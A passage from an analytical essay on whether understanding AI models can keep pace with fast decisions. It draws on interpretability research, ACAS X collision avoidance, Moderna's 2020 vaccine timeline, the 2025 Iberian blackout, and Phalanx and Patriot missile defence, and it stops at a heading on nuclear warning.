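The most direct evidence for the first part comes from very small networks. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built an automatic method that turns a trained recurrent network into a Python program. A recurrent network processes a list one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each item to the next as a memory.

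The method has four steps:

1. It trains networks of different sizes on a task, such as adding two binary numbers, and looks for the smallest one that gets every test example right.
2. It simplifies that network. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour, and training usually ends on a messy one, so the method converts the weights to a simpler equivalent and rounds those that are very close to whole numbers.
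3. It records the hidden states and looks for a pattern. For binary addition, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, which is what two yes-or-no values would produce. One was the digit to write down and the other the digit to carry. In other tasks the states stand for whole numbers on a stretched scale, so that 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 might represent 1, 2, 4 and 5. Once each state has a label, a table can list which state follows from each state and input.
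4. It searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table, and puts them into a Python loop.

For addition, the result was the method of carrying digits that children learn at school. The researchers then proved that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including those outside the tests. Such a proof is very hard to produce for a neural network.

The method solved 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had already dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so most of the failures occurred during extraction. Some networks were too noisy, which put a few wrong entries in the table, and others stored information as continuous quantities that did not form clusters. GPT-4 Turbo, given only example inputs and outputs, solved 30 tasks, but the extraction method solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo could not.

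Even a correct program can be hard to read. One network had learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without the second step, the extracted program was full of constants such as 198 and 483, and few readers would have guessed its purpose. With that step, the line that computed the answer was a + b + c + d + e.

Researchers have since moved on to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small transformers into a programming language designed to mirror how they compute, then remove whatever makes little difference to the answers. This often produced short, readable programs for tasks such as copying a sequence or checking brackets. They count a program as faithful if it gives the same response as the network on at least 90% of inputs,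 which might be too low a standard for software that nobody supervises. The method failed on networks that could not handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. Huang and colleagues suspect that these networks contain no simple program to extract.

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues instead trained models to be readable from the start by forcing most of their weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In one model, nine connections were enough to decide whether a piece of Python text should close with a single or a double quotation mark. Explaining each of three such mechanisms took about one researcher-day. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models make sense individually, which is not true of ordinary models.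 But Gao and colleagues say their models are extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

The largest models studied in this line of work are ordinary ones with up to about three billion parameters. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each word draws on other words. They showed a language model examples of what each head attended to and asked it to write a Python program to reproduce the pattern. Producing 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, cost about $150.

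Replacing a quarter of a model's heads with programs raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Replacing 30% to 40% of the heads did little harm to its answers on question-answering tests. However, many of those heads mattered little to begin with. In two of the three models in that comparison, deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them until a third or a half were gone. The programs also reproduce only which words a head attends to. The rest of the model, including how the head uses those words, was still a neural network.

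None of this work has given people a program for a valuable skill they did not already have. Goodfire's simple classifier for Alzheimer's disease is probably the closest to Hubinger's full proposal, but nobody needs its result within seconds.

### Collision avoidance computed in advance

Aviation uses preset responses when pilots have only seconds to act. Airliners carry a system called TCAS that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the two would be closest. Engineers wrote its rules by hand. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored a successor, ACAS X. Its designers modeled how aircraft move and how pilots respond, decided how bad each outcome would be, and had a computer work out the best advice for every situation in the model.

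The calculation uses a standard equation for decisions under uncertainty:

J(s) = the smallest value, over all possible advice a, of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)]

The situation, s, includes the difference in altitude, how fast each aircraft is climbing, and the time left before they are close horizontally. C is the immediate cost of giving advice a, and P is the probability that situation s′ comes next. J is the expected total cost from s onward if the system always gives the best advice. The computer starts at the end of the encounter, when it is clear whether the aircraft have collided, and works backwards in short steps.

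With made-up numbers, suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 1 point for an alert. If an alert would cut the risk of collision from 0.1% to 0.01%, the expected penalty is 10 points without the alert and 2 with it, so the system should issue the alert. If an alert would cut the risk from 0.005% to 0.001%, the expected penalty is 0.5 points without it and 1.1 with it, so the system should stay silent. Without a penalty for alerts, the system would alert pilots to the slightest risk, and they might learn to ignore it.

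The computer does all this long before the flight and stores the results in a table. During the flight, the system estimates the situation about once a second, looks up the score for each possible instruction to the pilots, and gives the one with the best score. Most of the response time is the few seconds the pilots need to react.

No one has read all of the table's millions of entries, but people understand the model, the costs and the method that produced it. They also tested the table's advice in huge numbers of simulated encounters and adjusted the costs when the advice was poor. For a version intended for drones, researchers compressed the table from gigabytes into small neural networks of a few megabytes. Others then proved mathematically that these networks behave correctly in certain situations. The networks are hard to read, but they are small enough for people to check in ways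 that nobody can yet check a large language model.

ACAS X shows that software can use the results of years of analysis to respond within seconds. Automatic protection on power grids and software hardened before an attack also depend on preparation. ACAS X does not show that people can get knowledge out of an AI model, because its designers supplied the knowledge themselves.

### What a preset response needs

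Google's rule and ACAS X both deal with events that recur. Airliners very rarely collide, but aircraft pass near each other every day, so the designers of ACAS X had plenty of data on how encounters unfold. Recurrence also makes long preparation worthwhile. A company would have little reason to spend two years on software for a decision it will face once, such as whether to merge with a particular rival, and it would have few past cases to test the software on.

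People also need a clear measure of success before an automatic search such as AlphaEvolve can work. Google DeepMind presents the system as especially helpful where people can measure progress systematically. Deciding what to measure can take much longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions. More people may now face this problem, since AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google's cloud customers in July 2026, according to Nawalgaria, a Google product manager.

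Finally, conditions have to stay stable long enough for the software to remain useful. The physics of flight does not change, although traffic and aircraft do. Google's workloads change faster, and a formula tuned to past jobs could gradually lose its advantage. Google can manage this by measuring stranded capacity and searching again. In another project, AlphaEvolve took days to improve a program that multiplies matrices on Google's chips. Such work used to take engineers several months according to the technical paper, or weeks according to the announcement. Faster searches shorten the update time, provided that people can check the new code as quickly.

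### Where preparation fails

Nobody can write a rule for a situation they have not imagined. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in July 2002, although both carried a working TCAS. The crew of a Russian airliner received a TCAS instruction to climb, but they obeyed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend. The crew of the other aircraft, a cargo jet, followed their TCAS instruction to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. TCAS could reverse an instruction when a crew did the opposite, but the conditions for a reversal did not cover this encounter. Engineers improved the rules, but European regulators did not require the new version on all existing airliners until December 2015, more than 13 years after the accident.

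A fallback can limit the harm from surprises. A data centre can leave a job in the queue until an engineer looks at the problem, and a factory robot can stop moving. But an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its software must either give advice or give none, and either choice may be wrong.

Some skills may also be too large to write down as readable code. In the translation method of Huang and colleagues, the number of variables in the unsimplified program grows roughly thirteenfold with each layer of a network that has 12 attention heads per layer. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 12 such layers, so its unsimplified program would have about 49 trillion variables. Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the full program by simplifying it in stages, but this works only if most of the program turns out to be unnecessary. That was often true for copying and checking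 brackets, but it may not be true for controlling a robot hand that has to pick up any object in a kitchen, a task close to Hubinger's own example of fine motor control. If the skill consists of millions of small adjustments, any program short enough to understand will leave out much of what makes the network useful.

The third weakness is that an opponent could exploit the software. Computing jobs do not try to defeat the scheduler, and two aircraft that both carry a collision-avoidance system coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. But a hostile pilot with a copy of the table could look for situations in which its advice helps him.

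Readable software may even make this easier. One mechanism that Gao and colleagues explained tracks how deeply lists are nested in Python code. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers realised that a long enough list would dilute the signal. When they tried such a list, the model closed it with the wrong number of brackets. The same trick worked on ordinary models of similar ability.

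The defenders can use the same understanding to find and fix such weaknesses first, and can keep the code secret. How well this works depends on whether they can update the code faster than the opponent can find another weakness.

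## Crisis response: a vaccine in 2020 and a blackout in 2025

A pandemic leaves people much more time to study the problem than a blackout does. Scientists could study the COVID-19 virus while the pandemic went on. In 2020 the American company Moderna took eleven months to bring a vaccine from the virus's genome to authorisation, and the vaccine was still badly needed when it arrived. On 28 April 2025 the power grids of Spain and Portugal went from apparently normal operation to total collapse in about a minute and a half, too fast for anyone to study the failure as it happened.

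### Two days of design and eleven months of everything else

Chinese authorities shared the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Moderna's vaccine is a strand of messenger RNA that instructs the body's cells to make the virus's spike protein, which the immune system then learns to recognise. Designing the vaccine meant choosing the exact version of the spike to encode. According to Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*, the company and the US government's Vaccine Research Center settled on a sequence on 13 January.

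A later Moderna announcement gives the dates of the first batch and the first human dose. The large trial began on 27 July, according to *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins* (2020), a statement by NIAID, the government institute that helped develop the vaccine. Moderna's president, Hoge (2021), told Congress that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised the vaccine for emergency use in December.

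| Interval in 2020 | Main work | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 January | Researchers choose the sequence | 2 |
| 13 January to 7 February | Moderna makes the first batch | 25 |
| 7 to 24 February | Moderna tests the batch and ships it | 17 |
| 24 February to 16 March | Doctors and regulators prepare the first trial | 21 |
| 16 March to 27 July | Small human trials and animal studies | 133 |
| 27 July to December | Large trial and regulatory review | about 140 |

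Only the first interval was spent mainly on understanding, and it took less than 1% of the time. A deployed model that supplied the right sequence without explanation as soon as the genome was published would have saved at most two days.

People also learned during the trials by observing how bodies responded to the vaccine. In slides for a US advisory committee, Moderna's Miller (2020) listed what the company needed before the large trial could start. The list included the immune response of the first volunteers after their second dose, a safety report from a second trial, and evidence from animals that the vaccine would not make a later infection worse. A network trained on existing data might have predicted some of these results, but regulators would still have wanted them confirmed by observation.

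The design took two days because researchers had done most of the thinking behind it years earlier. The spike changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and the most useful antibodies bind to the shape it has beforehand. By 2017, researchers studying MERS, a coronavirus that spreads from camels to people, had found that they could hold the spike in the earlier shape by replacing two of its amino acids with stiffer ones. The same change worked on the new virus. Moderna also had practice with the rest of the vaccine. A timeline by Flagship Pioneering, one of the company's backers, lists human trials of its messenger RNA vaccines against two pandemic influenza strains and against cytomegalovirus, all with results by 2019.

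If the virus had come from a family that nobody had studied, researchers could have needed months or years to work out which protein to target, and in which shape. Waiting for people to understand a model's findings might then have caused a large part of the delay. But if a model trained on viral proteins has learned how unfamiliar ones behave, researchers could extract that knowledge before an outbreak.

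### Fitting a vaccine into 100 days

Governments and companies have been trying to speed up the whole process since 2021 through the 100 Days Mission. It aims to have safe, effective and affordable tests, treatments and vaccines approved and ready for mass production within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*.

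If a 100-day deadline had started on 11 January 2020, Moderna would have used 65 days by the time the first volunteer got a dose. It would have had 35 days left for work that took about 273. No improvement in human understanding during the outbreak could save that much time. Most of the savings would have to come from work done beforehand, such as recruiting hospitals for trials, agreeing with regulators on what evidence they will accept, and testing vaccines against related viruses.

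Understanding could shorten the trials themselves, though. A large vaccine trial has to wait until enough unvaccinated volunteers have caught the disease to allow a comparison. If researchers know a correlate of protection, a blood measurement that predicts whether a person is protected, they may be able to judge a vaccine within weeks of the last dose. *100 Days Mission*, by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, reports minimal progress on finding correlates for key pathogens. Finding them would be a good problem for microscope AI because people can work on it between pandemics.

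A faster process would also leave less time for study during the outbreak. Ten days of study would have added about 3% to the 2020 timetable, but would take up a tenth of a 100-day timetable. The three months of study assumed earlier for an ordinary drug would take up nearly all of the 100 days.

The mission is well short of its goal. In January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* called the target "not yet achievable in many areas". Research funding fell again in the 2024 financial year, and deeper cuts followed in 2025, when the United States closed programmes for new COVID-19 vaccines and for antiviral drugs. According to CEPI, the US government had provided 60% of the funding between 2014 and 2023. Most of the 25 or so virus families known to infect people still lack a full set of approved tests, treatments and vaccines.

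In 2025, a coalition to develop antiviral drugs got ready to launch, several African countries strengthened their regulators and vaccine factories, and AI tools improved the choice of vaccine targets. But the Secretariat warns that arrangements for acting quickly on a new threat have still not been tested enough. Most of these obstacles concern money and institutions, and an AI agent would face them too.

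Speed still matters a great deal. Mona Nemer, who chairs the Secretariat, writes that having such products within 100 days might have saved millions of lives from COVID-19. Two days of study would therefore also have done harm, though much less than the whole delay did.

### From rising voltage to collapse in 84 seconds

The Iberian blackout began with voltage that was too high. In an alternating-current grid, some power, called reactive power, flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage.

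ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel published a 472-page report on 20 March 2026 and summarised it in a media briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the findings more fully.

In the half hour before the collapse, power flows across the grid twice swung back and forth. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting Spanish exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. These steps left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. The swings had pushed the voltage down for short periods, and operators had disconnected some shunt reactors to bring it back up. By 12:32 the voltage on the main 400-kilovolt network had settled below 420 kilovolts, the upper limit in most of Europe.

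From that minute on, it mattered that Spanish rules had wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to the electricity they generated, whatever the voltage. Suppose a plant absorbs 20 units of reactive power while generating 100 megawatts. If it halves its output because the market price has changed, it absorbs only 10, and the other 10 stay on the grid and push the voltage up. The plant's settings cause this even when the voltage is already too high.

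| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points. Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts, and about 208 megawatts of smaller wind and solar generation is lost |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 megawatts |
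| 12:33:19 | Generators in Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. Those to Morocco have already gone |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France disconnects, and the system collapses |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and made the next plant disconnect. Rooftop solar panels disconnected for the same reason, so households drew more from the grid just as it was losing generation. The next large loss came 19 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected. Three seconds later, the grid began to lose its connection with the rest of the continent.

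### What the automatic devices and the operators did

Automatic devices carried out nearly every disconnection in that sequence, so the blackout was partly a failure of preset responses. Overvoltage protection is meant to prevent damage to a plant's equipment. The panel found that some plants' protection was set to act at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and that some plants disconnected instantly, without a delay to allow the spike to pass. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was only 417.9 kilovolts, according to Modern Power Systems. It probably disconnected because fast changes on the main network had pushed the voltage too high on its other side.

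A second defence, automatic load shedding, worked as designed in both countries but could not help. When too little generation makes a grid's frequency fall, load shedding cuts off customers in stages until supply and demand match again. But cutting off customers also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit, warns in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that load shedding can speed up a collapse of this kind. The Spanish utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review and have an interest in who takes the blame, but this point is ordinary engineering.

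The third defence worked. The devices on the lines to France detected that the two grids had fallen out of step and separated them. A small area of southern France briefly lost power, and the rest of Europe was barely affected.

Human operators had few useful options by then. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. Operators had to decide to connect each remaining reactor and then switch it by hand, and there was no time. According to pv magazine, they also had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. Their analysis software would not have provided this information quickly enough. EPRI notes that such tools usually update every five to fifteen minutes, so after a burst of switching the analysis may be out of date. Spanish operators had made more than a hundred manual changes affecting voltage that morning,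 and had switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours.

They had better options earlier in the day. The length of the deadline depends on when the problem appeared, which is debatable. The deadline was 84 seconds if counted from 12:32:00, when the last rise in voltage began. But the first large voltage swings came at about 10:30, two hours before the collapse. A plant that could have helped control the voltage had dropped out the night before, and nobody replaced it. The number of such plants scheduled for the day was the lowest of 2025.

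Recordings that Endesa gave EPRI suggest the operators knew they were short of these plants in the south. They mentioned the market's merit order, which ranks plants by price, as an obstacle to getting more. EPRI observes that operators elsewhere would typically have started hydroelectric plants, which can help quickly. If a model had raised the alarm at 10:30, people would have had time to check its reasoning, but the alarm might have added little to what the operators already knew, and they would still have needed the authority and the willingness to pay for a safer grid.

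### Eleven months of study for the next 84 seconds

Engineers restored power long before anyone understood why it had failed. They started plants that can run without outside electricity and built small working grids around them, while France and Morocco supplied power across the borders. Several of these small grids collapsed, and telephone systems failed at some distributors and power stations. Portugal's grid was fully back at 00:22 on 29 April and Spain's at about 04:00, nearly 12 and 15.5 hours after the blackout began. The operators could do this because they had restoration plans, which depend less on the cause of a blackout than on the order in which equipment is switched back on.

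The explanation took until the following March. The panel spent months gathering data and reconstructing the sequence of events, then found that the blackout had no single cause. Its simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Many commentators had blamed a lack of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep turning, which grids lose as solar power replaces those generators. In the simulations, more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

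Most of their recommendations use that knowledge to improve preset responses. Grid operators should switch shunt reactors automatically. Renewable plants should respond to voltage instead of holding a fixed ratio, and small solar installations should stay connected through brief spikes. Engineers should check every plant's protection settings and design emergency plans to detect a fast rise in voltage. The panel also wants Spain to keep its network between 380 and 420 kilovolts. Spanish rules allowed up to 435 for short periods, but some plants only had to stay connected up to 435, so there was no margin.

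The panel's recommendations are voluntary, and rules can change on a separate schedule. In June 2025, without waiting for the panel, Spain's energy regulator approved a new procedure that lets renewable plants control voltage actively. It had been preparing the procedure since before the blackout. The government's own inquiry reported the same month, and ministers approved several measures by decree. Parliament rejected the decree in July, and the government brought back some of the measures in November. Better interpretability tools might have shortened the investigation, but they would not have sped up the parliamentary vote.

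There is some disagreement about how much automatic shunt reactors would achieve. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argues that they cannot make up for power stations that fail to provide the continuous voltage control the rules require. Blaming the power stations is convenient for Red Eléctrica, but the argument is technically reasonable because a reactor is either on or off, while a generator can adjust smoothly. The panel recommended improving both.

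Other countries already use the automatic version, including France, where roughly half of this equipment switches itself. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds, and 35 devices switched on or off in quick succession. The voltage was briefly too low and then too high, but EPRI credits the scheme with helping to prevent a collapse. Spain could probably have had something similar before April 2025. It had struggled with high voltage for years, and the causes of the blackout closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe, although the panel calls the blackout the first of its kind in Europe.

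### What an AI controller could have added

The timing test gives opposite results for the vaccine and the blackout. Understanding the virus well enough to design a vaccine took two days out of about 340, so a deployed model could have made little difference. The grid collapsed too fast for anyone to understand the failure as it happened. Even a tool that updated every five minutes, with an operator who grasped its output instantly, would have been more than three times too slow. The panel's investigation of the collapse took over 300,000 times as long as the collapse itself.

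That shows something automatic had to act in those 84 seconds, but not that it had to be an AI. An AI controller in charge at 12:32:00 could have done little more than the operators if people still had to switch the reactors by hand. With automatic switches, it could have connected reactors as the voltage rose, and it would have had 57 seconds before the first transformer disconnected. A simple device that connects a reactor whenever the voltage passes a set level could have done the same. By 12:33:16, with three seconds left, either would probably have been too late.

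An AI controller might do better at coordination. If each reactor responds only to its local voltage, too many may switch on together and pull the voltage too low. A controller with data from the whole grid might choose better which ones to switch on, and might also hold back load shedding when it would do harm. Engineers can write rules for much of this in advance. EPRI describes existing schemes that use precisely timed measurements across a wide area to control power plants and batteries. But a trained neural network might handle combinations of events that no rule covers.

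An AI controller would have to learn to do this from simulations, because real blackouts are rare, and the simulations available in 2025 left out important details. Neither grid operators nor distributors could observe most rooftop solar systems, and the panel could not establish why some of the smaller plants had disconnected. Once engineers can simulate a failure accurately, they can often find a simple rule that prevents it. The case for AI is therefore strongest for failures that nobody has thought to simulate, but nobody can test the controller on those failures either. Its mistakes could do serious damage. One drastic remedy for high voltage is to black out the affected region deliberately to save the rest, and EPRI calls this very risky even when the scheme is carefully designed.

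Research on AI grid control has mostly dealt with slower problems. Since 2019, France's grid operator, RTE, has run competitions in which AI agents operate a simulated grid, usually in five-minute steps, to prevent overloaded lines. In 2025 Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues worked with grid operators to turn RTE's simulator into a benchmark called RL2Grid. They tested standard reinforcement learning methods on it and concluded that real grids would need new methods. An agent that acts every five minutes would have acted at most once between 12:32:00 and the collapse. The panel described the solutions to the Iberian failures as already technically feasible, and none of the recommendations reported by Power Magazine was for an AI controller.

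AI could be more useful before a blackout. A model with no access to the grid's switches might search millions of simulated grid conditions for those in which one disconnection leads to another. Engineers could then study the results and change the settings. EPRI suggests a modest version, in which operators introduce power swings into a simulation to see how the grid responds.

This works as long as engineers can revise the settings as fast as solar plants and batteries replace older generators. Suppose new equipment makes the protection settings obsolete every ten years, and engineers need three years to discover this, agree on new settings and install them. By the earlier formula, the settings would be out of date 30% of the time. If that happened every four years, they would be out of date 75% of the time, and the case for a controller that adapts by itself would be much stronger. Even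 then, operators could gain time by keeping the voltage well below the level at which plants disconnect, although that costs money every day.

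## Missile defence and nuclear warning

For decades, governments have had to decide which military tasks may run without a person judging each step. Navies let a computer fire the guns that are a warship's last defence against missiles, because an incoming missile may be seconds away. A president who hears of a nuclear attack may have only minutes to respond, yet several nuclear-armed governments have promised that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

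### Ninety seconds from the horizon to the ship

Many warships carry Phalanx, an American gun with its own radar and computer. Anti-ship missiles often fly a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the earth hides them for most of their flight. A radar can see a low-flying missile at a distance of roughly

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. With the radar at 20 metres and the missile at 5, d is about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, just under the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one flying three times as fast covers it in 31. The gun is useful only over the last 1.5 kilometres or so, which leaves it about five seconds against the slower missile and less than two against the faster one.

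Phalanx's search radar detects an object and tracks it long enough to measure its course and speed. The computer then checks whether the object is approaching, is on course to hit the ship, and is moving at a speed between set limits. If the object meets all three conditions, a second radar tracks it closely while the gun fires about 75 rounds a second. This radar also tracks the bullets so the computer can correct the gun's aim. Phalanx stops firing when the target is destroyed or no longer a threat, then searches for the next one.

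The Phalanx gun uses preset responses that engineers worked out in the 1970s. A captain decides beforehand whether to switch it to automatic. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark, whose Phalanx was on standby, and 37 sailors died. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile.

Classification is harder for Patriot, an American system that defends a wider area with guided missiles, because its radar sees much further, into airspace that friendly aircraft also use. The computer sorts each object by its speed, height and flight path, and by whether it answers a coded radio challenge as friendly aircraft should. The crew see the result as a symbol on a screen. They can approve each launch, or put the system in automatic mode and intervene only to stop it.

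### The exception for attacks that leave no time

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets out American policy on such weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). Phalanx in automatic mode fits that definition, although it was not trained on data.

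Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before use. Paragraph 1.2.d.(2) exempts systems that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses more weapons than the defenders can handle one by one. To qualify, a system must have an operator supervising it, select only objects as targets, not people, and protect a staffed installation or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft. The exemption covers only the senior review. The weapon must still pass realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and its design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

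The U.S. Department of Defense worded the exception in much the same way in 2012 for crewed installations and vehicles. The 2023 version added networked defences located elsewhere and a separate exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles. War on the Rocks points out that the directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. The same article argues that "human in the loop" is misleading even for conventional weapons, and that what counts is the judgement people exercise before deploying one.

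The directive did not change in 2025. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 update as the latest. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That deadline passed on 3 September, but no replacement seems to have been published yet, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

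The new version will probably allow more. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how a hurried rewrite would prevent friendly fire, and whether opponents might deliberately provoke it.

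### What the Patriot crews could have known

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery under human supervision shot down a friendly aircraft, a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not respond to the radio challenge, probably because its equipment had lost power. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was coming at them.

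The board found that the criteria for an anti-radiation missile were far too broad, because engineers had based them on weapons from around the world, not on those Iraq had. The crew's training had covered generic threats but not how to spot false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

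On 2 April 2003 a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot. The system had reported a ballistic missile, but according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the track was false, probably because of interference between radars. An officer who saw the track ordered the launchers to be made ready. Because they were in automatic mode, they then fired without a further command.

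In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It said the system operated largely automatically and its operators were trained to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack. But during the main fighting Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a tiny error rate was dangerous. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

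A right to veto helps only if the operator can tell false alarms from real ones better than the computer can. The nine missiles and two aircraft amount to eleven requests to fire. Operators who see only the computer's symbol can do no better than block requests at random. If they block 20%, they spare 0.4 aircraft on average and let 1.8 missiles through. If a working link to other radars and to the flight schedule let them block 80% of the false alarms but only 5% of the real ones, they would spare 1.6 aircraft on average and let 0.45 missiles through.

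In the Tornado case, a minute might have been enough, because the crew did not need to understand the classifier. They needed only one more fact, or the confidence to wait a few seconds. With five seconds left, even a well-informed Phalanx operator could do little, so a veto is almost useless as a check on an individual shot. The operator can still switch the gun off when a friendly helicopter is due, but the same information would protect more aircraft if engineers fed it to the computer.

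More time does not guarantee a better decision. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls ordering his soldiers in Afghanistan to fire on a position that turned out to be held by other American troops. The firefight had already lasted twenty hours, and radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all seemed to agree.

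Ramos concludes that people must keep the lethal decision in ground combat, while autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter. The distinction is sensible in general, but the Patriot losses show that friendly aircraft can clutter the sky too.

### Decoys and drones that change

Phalanx's rule is hard to evade because it depends on the missile approaching the ship, as it must to hit it. But a decoy can approach too, and the 2023 directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure.

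The best evidence of strain comes from Russia's war in Ukraine. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia was sending. Suppose a city has 30 interceptors that never miss, and 20 armed drones arrive together with 60 decoys. If the defenders cannot tell them apart, they hit 30 of the 80 targets, and on average 12.5 armed drones get through. If they can identify and ignore half of the decoys, an average of 8 get through. More interceptors would also help, so classification is only part of the problem.

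Ballistic missiles have also become harder to hit. An interceptor flies towards the point where its computer predicts the target will be. If the target swerves at 50 metres per second squared, about five times the acceleration of gravity, it is 100 metres off its predicted path after two seconds (½ × 50 × 2²), and the interceptor has to correct in time. In 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Ukraine was struggling to use Patriot consistently against Russian missiles that manoeuvre in this way. According to the Financial Times, Ukraine intercepted 37% of ballistic missiles in August 2025 and 6% in September. Each figure covers only one month, and a shortage of interceptors may explain part of the fall.

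Some drones now choose their own targets. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* describes a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Investigators who examined the wreckage concluded that people had directed the drone to the station and that its software had then picked a target, probably the propane tanks. A common defence is to jam the radio link between drone and pilot, but this doesn't stop a drone that no longer needs the link. However, one strike doesn't show how often defences fail.

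Much of this adaptation happens between attacks, over weeks or months, so whether engineered rules can keep up depends on how quickly they can be updated. Paperwork may account for a large part of the update time. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes approval of counter-drone weapons as historically lengthy. A Pentagon memorandum issued in November 2026 aims to cut approval to operate a tested system from months to days or weeks, and to finish most legal reviews within ten days, according to the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

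Suppose engineers need 20 days to understand a new drone and write a response, approval takes another 90 days, and the opponent changes its drones every 60 days. The update time is 110 days, so by the earlier formula the defence is always out of date. If approval took 10 days, the update time would fall to 30 days and the defence would be out of date half the time. Faster understanding alone could not achieve this, because approval takes longer than the 60 days between drone changes. But hurried approval might let through another rule as loose as the one that led to the deaths of the Tornado crew.

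Rules written between attacks would fail against drones that adapt to the defenders' actions during an attack. Defenders might then need a trained network to sort targets, and would have to let it act before anyone understood how it sorted them. But they could use it only to tell decoys from armed drones, and leave the rest to ordinary software. Engineers might later work out what the network relies on, such as the way a light decoy moves in the wind, and write that as a rule.

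### Minutes to decide on nuclear war
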